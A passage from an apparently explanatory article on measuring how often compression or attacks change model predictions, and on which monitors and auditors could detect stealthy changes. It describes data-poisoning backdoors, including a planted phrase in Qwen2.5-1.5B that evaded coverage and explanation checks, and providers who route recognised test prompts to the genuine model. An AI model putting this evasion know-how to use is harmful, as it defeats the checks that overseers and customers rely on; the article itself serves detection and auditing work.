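|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash, Q4_K_M | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | 0.36 points | 96.5% |
| Clef-flash, NVFP4 | 1,426 | 769 | 472 | 185 | 0.95 points | 95.4% |
| Clef, Q4_K_M | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | 0.02 points | 96.8% |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | 0.65 points | 95.2% |

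Clef was right on 83.7% of the questions before compression. These figures imply that Q4_K_M changed 1.7% of its right answers and 11% of its wrong ones, and that 76% of the changed wrong answers became right. That share is probably high because many of the questions have only two or three options and the correct option is often the model's second choice. Gains and losses balanced, even though Clef had far fewer wrong answers than right ones, because its wrong answers changed more often and usually became right when they did.

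### Identical scores in the public record

To find out how common such cancellation is, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 pairs from public evaluation records for the single-author preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. Each pair is a compressed model and its original on one task, and the models have between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so churn was typically about five times as large. Compression has become gentler since 2023, with median churn of 4.8% and a median change in accuracy of 0.9 points in the newer releases, but the ratio has hardly changed.

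In 145 pairs, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. In the most extreme pair, a 2023 model was tested on 198 questions from one MMLU subject. Compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right (17.17% each), so accuracy did not change although about a third of the outcomes did. Singh warns that gains and losses are more likely to match by chance in such a small test, and that this pair is not typical. Median churn among the 145 pairs was 7.2%.

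Most of the records cover models that volunteers compressed and chose to submit to a public leaderboard. The rest come from one vendor that tested its own releases, so the records are not a representative sample of compressed models.

Singh's churn also leaves out changes between wrong answers, so agreement can be lower than 100% minus churn. Singh reports both figures for a separate experiment, which compressed the language model Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and compared the two versions on 1,000 mathematical word problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%. Churn was 17.66%, but 28.7% of the answers differed, so agreement was 71.3%. The two versions gave different wrong answers to about 11% of the problems, which can easily happen when an answer can be any number.

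*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses another measure with a confusingly similar name. Its "correctness agreement" is the share of items that both models get right. Two models that always give the same answer would score only as high as their accuracy. The measure converts to churn if both accuracies are known:

churn = first accuracy + second accuracy − 2 × share both get right

For the bird app, this gives 80% + 79% − 2 × 76% = 7%.

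### Testing whether losses exceed gains

To check whether compression made a model worse, researchers can compare losses with gains using McNemar's test, described earlier. Singh's extreme pair has 34 of each, so the p-value is 1.0.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the test for compressed models, in which only an excess of losses over gains counts as evidence of damage. Suppose compression makes 26 correct answers wrong (losses) and 14 wrong answers right (gains). A split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time, while a split with at least 26 losses would occur 4% of the time. The one-sided test is therefore more likely to detect real damage.

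A p-value of 1.0 means the data contain no evidence of a net loss. It doesn't show that the two accuracies are equal, since a small test can detect only large differences. It also gives no information about how many predictions changed, since a model with one loss and one gain would have the same p-value as the model with 34 of each.

### Testing whether the difference is small

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin m in advance, say 2 points, and starts from the assumption that the true accuracies differ by at least that much. To claim equivalence, they must reject both a loss of 2 points or more and a gain of 2 points or more, each at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% interval for the change in accuracy to lie entirely between −2 and +2 points. With n items, the interval is approximately

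(gains − losses) / n ± 1.645 × √(churn / n)

The table applies both tests to published counts, treating the items as independent. The p-values are two-sided.

| Compressed model | Items | Losses | Gains | McNemar p-value | 90% interval for change in accuracy | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's extreme pair | 198 | 34 | 34 | 1.0 | −6.9 to +6.9 points | Not shown |
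| Clef, Q4_K_M | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | 0.87 | −0.17 to +0.14 points | Yes |
| Clef, NVFP4 | 31,275 | 762 | 560 | below 0.001 | −0.84 to −0.45 points | Yes |

McNemar's test detects no net loss in Singh's extreme pair or in Clef with Q4_K_M, but only Clef has enough test items to establish equivalence. Clef's loss with NVFP4 is statistically significant but smaller than 2 points, so a researcher could truthfully report both a loss and equivalence. Most of the comparisons Singh collected support neither conclusion. Among the volunteers' models, 4.9% passed the equivalence test at 2 points, 26.5% differed detectably from the original, and about 69% did neither.

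Both tests concern accuracy. Clef with Q4_K_M would pass an equivalence test even at a margin of 0.2 points, although 1,000 of its predictions changed.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of items a researcher should plan for if the true difference in accuracy is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p_d / m)²

Here p_d is churn. On each item, the change in correctness is −1, 0 or +1, and if losses and gains are equally likely, its variance is simply the share of items that change. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level, and the 0.842 is meant to give the test an 80% chance of success. For the two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B, churn is 0.1766, and with a margin of 0.02,

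n = (2.487 × 0.420 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,730

Singh tested 1,000 items, too few to support a claim of equivalence at this margin. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of items needed. A harder benchmark can require fewer items. MMLU needs 2,164 at typical churn, while GPQA, a harder set of science questions, needs only 749 because compression changes fewer outcomes on it.

These numbers are somewhat too low. With 0.842, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of success, but a claim of equivalence requires both to succeed. When the true difference is zero, the chance that both succeed is only 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80% and increases the requirement in the example from 2,730 to about 3,780.

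The formula also helps plan a study of an attack, because churn is never larger than one minus agreement. If a pilot on unlabelled inputs gives 99% agreement, churn is probably about 1% at most. Showing that the attack moves accuracy by less than half a point would then take about 3,400 labelled inputs.

### Changes when the model stays the same

An unaltered model can give two different predictions for the same input, even without deliberate randomness. Computers round the result of each step, so the order of the steps can change the final result. Rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, explain that software often chooses the order according to batch size, the number of inputs it processes together.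 The noise floor is the share of predictions that change for reasons like this.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it on 2,400 questions per model. The engines in the table (llama.cpp, vLLM and transformers) are programs that run a model. A kernel is a low-level routine for one part of the calculation.

| What differed between the two runs | Clef-flash, predictions changed | Clef, predictions changed |
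|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Switch from transformers to another engine | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Without any change to the model, agreement ranged from 99.1% to 100%. Compression to 4 bits changed clearly more predictions than any source of noise did. The mildest 8-bit format changed 21 predictions on Clef-flash, hardly more than the 20 that changed when the researchers restarted a 4-bit version of the same model. The earlier counts on 31,275 questions also include the effect of switching engines, which on its own changed about 155 of Clef's predictions.

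A single repeat can underestimate the noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit vLLM version of Clef a third time, its predictions differed from the second run's in 4 cases and from the first run's in 22, for reasons they could not establish.

In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested their model Laya, which has 421 million parameters and chooses among named options. They ran it with batches of 1, 4, 16 and 64 inputs and with the inputs in reverse order. None of its 2,294 predictions changed, which gives a noise floor of 0% with a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 0.17%. They used one graphics processor, one engine and 32-bit arithmetic, and they describe the result as a lower limit on the noise a change of software would add.

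The higher precision is probably one reason for the difference. Kasa and colleagues tested 158 text classifiers and found that changing only the batch size altered no labels with 32-bit arithmetic. With a 16-bit format, it altered some labels and shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points.

Rerunning identical batches may not reveal the noise. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-bit method whose rounding depends on which inputs share a batch. Repeating the same arrangement changed no choices, but rearranging the inputs changed 0.8–6.4% of choices, depending on the model. These changes were 57–119% as large as the measured effect of compression, so a researcher who compared two different arrangements could mistake the effect of batching for that of compression.

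### Which predictions change

Compression changes predictions most often when the model is unsure. Clef-flash gave its top option less than 70% probability on 16% of the questions, and those questions contained 86–100% of the changed predictions, depending on the compression format.

Khan and Tiwari measured how well the margin in the uncompressed model predicts which answers compression will change. They define the margin as the difference in log probability between the top two options. Between a prediction that changed and one that did not, the changed one had the smaller original margin 99% of the time with 8-bit rounding, 91% with 4-bit rounding, and 72% when they instead removed a quarter of the model's attention heads.

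These results are only about compression, because the repeated runs produced no changes to predict. But Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern for rounding noise, which changed labels only when the top two classes were nearly tied.

Padding, the filler that software adds to make all texts in a batch equally long, can also change predictions. In some of Kasa and colleagues' classifiers, extra padding shifted the position the model assigned to every real word, so the model received a different input. This changed about 10% of predicted labels, including some confident ones. A text attack that makes inputs longer could also change the padding, and the researcher would then need to separate the effect of the padding from that of the attack's edits.

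The noise floor also depends on the test inputs, because some datasets contain many more near-ties than others. Only 4% of Laya's predictions had a margin below 1 on questions like those in its training data, compared with 59% on questions from public benchmarks. A margin below 1 means that the top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of predictions on the training-like questions and 21.4% on the benchmark questions. A baseline measured on one dataset therefore cannot be used for another, even with the same model.

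### What 99% agreement means without a repeated clean run

Suppose an attack leaves 990 of 1,000 predictions unchanged, and the researchers ran the clean inputs only once. They can't tell from the 99% agreement how many of the ten changes the attack caused. If the system is perfectly repeatable, the attack caused all ten. If its noise floor is 0.92%, the highest in the table, we would expect about nine predictions to change even without the attack.

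A second clean run would help distinguish these cases. Suppose it changes eight predictions, none of them among the ten that changed under attack. McNemar's test works too, with "changed" and "unchanged" in place of "right" and "wrong". A split of ten to eight gives a p-value of 0.81, so there is no evidence that the attack changes more predictions than a rerun does. If the second clean run changes no predictions, the split is ten to zero and the p-value is 0.002.

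Subtracting the noise from the attack's figure is less reliable, because changes from different sources can overlap or cancel. Compressing Clef-flash to one 8-bit format changed 51 predictions when the engine stayed the same, but only 47 when the engine changed as well.

When an attacker claims to leave decisions intact, a missing repeat is usually a small problem, because noise tends to lower agreement and the true effect is probably no larger than reported. A missing repeat matters more when a paper claims that one attack is stealthier than another because it has 99.5% agreement instead of 99%, since that difference is within the range of noise that Blagojevich and Sunderland found. The per-input energy attack on SHD changed only 0.09% of predictions, which is less than any non-zero noise figure in the table, although those figures come from very different models. For attacks that try to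 change predictions, noise inflates the fooling rate, but one extra percentage point hardly matters when the rate is 90%.

The repeated clean run should vary whatever differed between the clean and attacked runs. If the researchers restarted the server or rearranged the batches between those runs, they should do the same for the repeat, preferably several times. If they ran everything in one session with the same batches and 32-bit arithmetic, the repeat will probably show no changes.

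When an attack alters the model, a model changed without an attacker is a better baseline than a rerun of the original. If the attacker trained a poisoned model from scratch, the baseline should be a model retrained without poisoning, because retraining alone changes predictions. If the attacker edited the weights of an existing model, a compressed copy of the original is a better baseline, because compression also makes small changes to trained weights.

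## Who would notice an attack with a given agreement figure

A researcher has the clean inputs and can run the model on them again, but the operator of a deployed system usually does not have them. If someone alters a photograph before it reaches a bird identification app, the app receives only the altered version. The operator then has no clean prediction to compare with the app's answer and cannot calculate agreement.

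Whether anyone notices an attack depends on what they can observe. An operator who never learns the true labels may miss an attack with 73% agreement. Someone who measures the model's power use may easily notice an attack even if agreement is 100%.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. They found that people across the field want to monitor AI systems after deployment, but that validated methods are still at an early stage. According to *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, Mondaq's commentary on the report, reliable true labels are often unavailable at scale in live use.

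The detection probabilities and sample sizes below are arithmetic, not measurements, unless a named study reports them. They assume that inputs are independent.

### An observer with something to compare

An operator can sometimes obtain a clean prediction by other means. A second camera that the attacker has not reached would supply an unaltered photograph, but some answers would differ even without an attack because two cameras never take identical pictures. If the attacker changed the model, the operator can compare it with a trusted copy of the original.

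The operator could also store clean recordings with the model's answers and replay them later. Whether this works depends on where the attack enters. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could add their universal perturbation through altered sensor software or through a fixed light in the camera's view. Replaying the recordings would expose the altered software if they pass through it, but would not expose the light.

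For an observer with such pairs, agreement predicts detection. If agreement is A and the system is perfectly repeatable, the chance of seeing at least one changed prediction in n inputs is

1 − Aⁿ

With 98% agreement, the chance that at least one of 50 predictions changes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 149 inputs, it is 95%. The accuracy drop is irrelevant here because a corrected answer reveals the attack just as a new error does.

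An attack is much harder to detect when some predictions also change between clean runs. Suppose 1% of them do, slightly more than the highest rate that Blagojevich and Sunderland measured without altering the model. An observer who raises an alarm at the first difference would then do so in about 40% of clean batches of 50. To keep false alarms below 5%, the observer has to wait for three differences. If the attacked run differs from the clean one on 2% of inputs in total, this stricter threshold lowers the chance of detection in a batch of 50 from 64% to 8%. An 80% chance of detection requires about 900 inputs, compared with 80 when there is no noise.

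An observer who can choose the inputs may detect an attack much more often than average agreement suggests. Suppose an attack changes 1% of a model's ordinary predictions but half of its predictions on inputs where the top two answers are nearly tied. An observer would notice the change 5% of the time by testing five ordinary inputs, and 97% of the time by testing five near-ties.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use this idea to check whether a language-model service has changed. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a prompt with two tokens tied for first place produces both over repeated requests. They find such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so they later repeat the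 prompts and compare how often each token appears. On most of the commercial services they tested, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find these prompts. The method matched the best monitors that read probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of other text-only methods.

### An observer who learns the true labels later

Some operators eventually find out which predictions were right. A lender, for example, learns months later which borrowers repaid. This observer has no clean predictions, but can compare recent accuracy with the usual level, so the accuracy drop predicts detection. If the usual accuracy p is known exactly, an 80% chance of detecting a drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about

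n ≈ 6.2 × p(1 − p) / drop²

inputs. The 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², from the same two numbers as in the formula for equivalence tests. The table applies both formulas to the two energy attacks on spoken digits, where clean accuracy was 76.15%. It gives the number of inputs for an 80% chance of detection, with no noise for the paired observer.

| Attack | Agreement | Accuracy drop | Inputs for a paired observer | Inputs for an observer with labels |
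|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 73% | 10.35 points | 6 | about 105 |
| Per-input | 99.91% | 0.09 points | about 1,800 | about 1.4 million |

An operator who labels 100 recordings a day would need about a day to detect the universal attack and 38 years to detect the per-input one. If an attacker halves both the share of changed predictions and the accuracy drop, the paired observer needs about twice as many inputs to detect the attack, and the observer with labels needs four times as many.

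In practice, nobody knows the usual accuracy exactly. An estimate from 2,264 test recordings has a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points, so even unlimited new recordings would not reliably reveal a drop of 0.09 points. Accuracy can also fall much further without an attack. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, followed a classifier of Telegram posts for several months after training, and its error rate rose from 13% to 35%.

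### An observer who sees only the mix of answers

Without labels, an operator can still count how often the system gives each answer. Suppose "pigeon" normally makes up 10% of the bird app's answers and an attack raises it to 15%. Using the formula above, with the class's normal share in place of p and the change in share in place of the drop, the operator would need about 220 photographs to detect the change.

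Only changed predictions can affect a class's share of the answers, so no share can move by more than one minus agreement, and it may move by much less. If an attack changes 5% of all answers from "robin" to "sparrow" and another 5% from "sparrow" to "robin", agreement is 90% but each class's share stays the same. An observer who sees only these shares would not notice the attack, however many photographs the model classified. The net change in each share predicts detection by this observer better than agreement or accuracy does, and researchers can calculate it without labels from the same predictions they use for agreement.

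The mix of answers can reveal harm that does not show in overall accuracy. In Dahme's study of vehicle sounds, the attack made a classifier mistake nearly all trucks for cars without lowering its overall accuracy. If the clean model had answered "truck" for 2.7% of recordings, which is the trucks' share of the data, the chance of 110 recordings in a row without that answer would be less than 5%. But the mix also changes for harmless reasons, such as roadworks that divert trucks, so the operator needs to know how much variation is normal.

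### A user who knows the right answer

An experienced birdwatcher can immediately recognise when an app gives a bird the wrong name. They notice new errors, but are unlikely to complain when an attack corrects an old one. A few extra mistakes also attract less attention if the app already makes many.

The universal energy attack lowered accuracy less on handwritten digits than on spoken ones, but it increased the number of errors by a much larger factor, so the smaller drop would probably be more noticeable. An observer with labels would also detect it sooner, after about 43 recordings. That figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula above is inaccurate when accuracy is close to 100%.

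Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how users of its Claude language model noticed a problem that the company's evaluations had missed. From 5 August 2025, an accidental fault sent about 0.8% of requests for one version of the model to the wrong servers. Users began to report worse answers, but at first the company found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped. The misrouting peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August.

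A misrouted request could still receive a good answer, so these percentages are not disagreement rates. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A separate fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a user could recognise that error without knowing the right answer.

The averages also didn't show how unevenly the misrouting affected users. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others got none. The formula 1 − Aⁿ assumes that changes occur independently. When they are concentrated on a few users, fewer people see any change, but those who do have much more reason to report it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another case, in April 2026, in which user reports led the company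 to faults in its products.

### Observers who read something other than the answer

Agreement cannot predict whether someone who monitors energy use, response time, probabilities or explanations will notice an attack. That depends on how far the attack shifts the monitored quantity relative to its normal variation. In the attack on confidence, for example, confidence changed drastically while every answer stayed the same.

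Suppose a device's energy use normally varies between recordings with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. An attack that raises average energy use by 9%, which is the universal attack paper's estimate for gestures, would take about 6.2 × 0.20² / 0.09² ≈ 31 recordings to detect. A user who sees only a battery indicator might blame the faster drain on an ageing battery.

A monitor could also detect an attack from the inputs. Raptis and Stratigopoulos penalise flips in their per-input attack partly to make this harder. Their universal attack seems easier to detect, because it flips the same positions in every recording. A position that normally has a spike in 1% of recordings would have one in 99% of attacked recordings, and a monitor that tracked each position could notice this after very few attacked recordings. Raptis and Stratigopoulos do not report testing such a monitor.

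### Checking whether a service still runs the same model

Customers of a language-model service often want to know whether the provider has altered the model, for example by compressing it to save money. They can choose the prompts and store earlier answers, which makes them paired observers. But even an unaltered model often gives different answers to the same prompt because of random word choice.

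Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted reference. If k measures how similar two answers are, the distance between the sets is

(average k within the reference answers) + (average k within the service's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, each average is an agreement rate. Suppose two reference runs agree on 60% of answers, two runs of the service also agree on 60%, and the reference and the service agree on 50%. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The calculation therefore includes the noise floor.

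Long answers are almost never identical, so with few samples all three rates would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions where two answers have the same token. They also warn that a measure based only on whether answers are right can miss a changed model completely.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, their test detected compression and other alterations with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. They applied it to 31 commercial services running Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A positive result shows only that the answers differ in distribution, and the cause could be harmless.

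Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitor probabilities instead of text. They send a service the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These vary even when the model hasn't changed, so they average ten requests from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would produce. They compared this method with two other monitors on 290 altered versions of five open models. AUROC measures how well each monitor separates altered models from unaltered ones.

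| What the monitor compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly samples for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Text, with the test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for probabilities and accuracy overlap, so the clearest advantage of reading probabilities is that it costs less. The accuracy monitor compares the two models question by question, so gains and losses do not cancel out, and the result is closer to churn than to the accuracy drop. An operator who watched only the total score would probably detect less. Reading probabilities is not always possible, because only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned them.

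*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) extends text-only testing to a provider who uses a cheaper model for only some requests, or who recognises test prompts and sends those to the genuine model. For each prompt, an auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local reference, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across prompts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that this test and the one by Gao and colleagues both compare distributions. If the service and the reference used the same random seed, an auditor could compare their outputs one by one, which is closer to measuring agreement.

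*KBF* (2026) detects model substitutions by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It reports catching all 155 economically relevant substitutions and rejecting none of the 16 services that ran the right model. Because there were only 16 of these services, the 95% Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate reaches 19%.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because honest providers also choose different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sets alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate all this honest variation. At those thresholds, adapted versions of the rank-based test and the test by Gao and colleagues had no power to detect a provider who replaced the model on 10% of 200 requests. Such a provider leaves at least 90% of the answers unchanged.

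The preprint's own test measures how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very unusual. It detected the main substitute models in 33–100% of simulated audits at the same 10% rate, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real services. But in one setting it never detected an older version of the model on the developer's own platform. Even when that version answered 25% of requests, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

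### A poisoning attack that raised validation accuracy

Shakhovska and colleagues also tested whether common monitors would notice an attack on the training data. Their classifier predicts whether people will widely forward posts from eleven war-reporting Telegram channels. The attacker adds a rare textual cue to some widely forwarded training posts, then to other posts after deployment.

As the share of those training posts with the cue rose from 0% to 80%, the share of the attacker's posts that the model misclassified as widely forwarded rose from 28% to 88%. Validation accuracy also rose, from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier. With conformal prediction, a model returns a set of possible labels, and coverage, the share of these sets that include the true label, stayed at its 90% target.

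If the researchers used the same posts at both settings, the two models disagreed on at least 60% of posts with the cue, since the share misread rose by 60 points. An operator who watched only for falling accuracy would have seen a 16-point improvement, but a rise of that size is about as easy to detect as a fall and takes about 48 labelled posts. The mix of answers might also reveal the attack. If a tenth of incoming posts carried the cue, the share the model labels as widely forwarded would rise by about six points. If that share is normally half, the operator could detect the rise with around 430 unlabelled posts.

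The model's explanations also changed under the attack. The distance between the weights it gave to text features and a reference profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18, where zero means no change. Half of the 20 largest increases in weight belonged to the cue, so an auditor who looked at individual features would have had a strong lead. The distance alone would not have raised an alarm, because it stayed below the researchers' limit of 0.20. A shortage of training data raised it to 0.33 without any attack.

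The distance correlated with attack success at 0.79 across attack strengths, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the attacker increased both by planting more cues.

Their test on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was less favourable to explanation monitoring. An attack using a planted phrase reached 99% success when the attacker poisoned 20% of one class, while coverage on clean data stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanations did not reveal the attack either, because the researchers calculated them on texts without the phrase.

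Shakhovska and colleagues prove that monitors based on predictions alone cannot detect some altered models before deployment. If two models are identical except that one also gives weight to a feature absent from every test input, their predictions on those inputs match, and so do their accuracy, calibration and coverage. Any test based on these results will flag both models equally often. To tell them apart, an auditor has to examine how the models reach their decisions. The theorem does not cover monitoring predictions after deployment, when the feature may start to appear.

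They also built a monitor for use after deployment that needs no labels. It combines changes in the inputs and explanations with the model's uncertainty. The monitor ranked the years 2019 to 2023 by expected error on Reddit posts about climate, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by true error. A random ranking of five years would do at least this well about 4% of the time. The changes in the data were natural drift, so the result does not show that the monitor would detect an attacker.

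### Which figure to report first

Agreement is a good first figure for stealth because it needs no labels and limits both the change in accuracy and the change in the mix of answers. It also limits how well a whole group of observers can do. Consider anyone who sees predictions and perhaps true labels, but nothing else that the attack alters. If none of n predictions changes, this observer sees exactly what they would have seen without the attack. That happens with probability Aⁿ, so

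chance of detection − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − Aⁿ

This applies to the operator who gets labels late, the operator who sees only the mix of answers, and the user who knows the right name. For the per-input attack on spoken digits, none of them could achieve a detection rate on 100 recordings more than 8.5 percentage points above their false-alarm rate, whatever statistic they used. The theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues corresponds to the case where A is 100%.

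The limit on the chance of noticing an attack becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. At 99.9% agreement, it is 10% for 100 inputs but 99.995% for 10,000, although most real observers would still notice nothing. An attack that changes 10% of predictions, making as many correct as it makes wrong, could indefinitely escape an operator who tracks accuracy. For that operator, the accuracy drop is the more realistic figure, and many operators already know how to interpret it. The accuracy drop is falsely reassuring when someone else has a reference copy, or when the operator has too few labels to detect it.

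Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by running monitors and reporting how often each one detects the attack in a stated number of inputs, at a stated false-alarm rate. Of the three approaches, only this one covers energy, probabilities and explanations. But the result depends on which monitors they choose, and better ones may appear later. For example, the two earlier tests of language-model services had no power against the substitutions in *API-TAIL*, while the new test detected most of them.

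For an attack meant to preserve predictions, it therefore makes sense to report agreement first, with the noise floor and the accuracy drop, and then test a monitor that measures what the attack is supposed to change, such as energy use or timing for a sponge attack.
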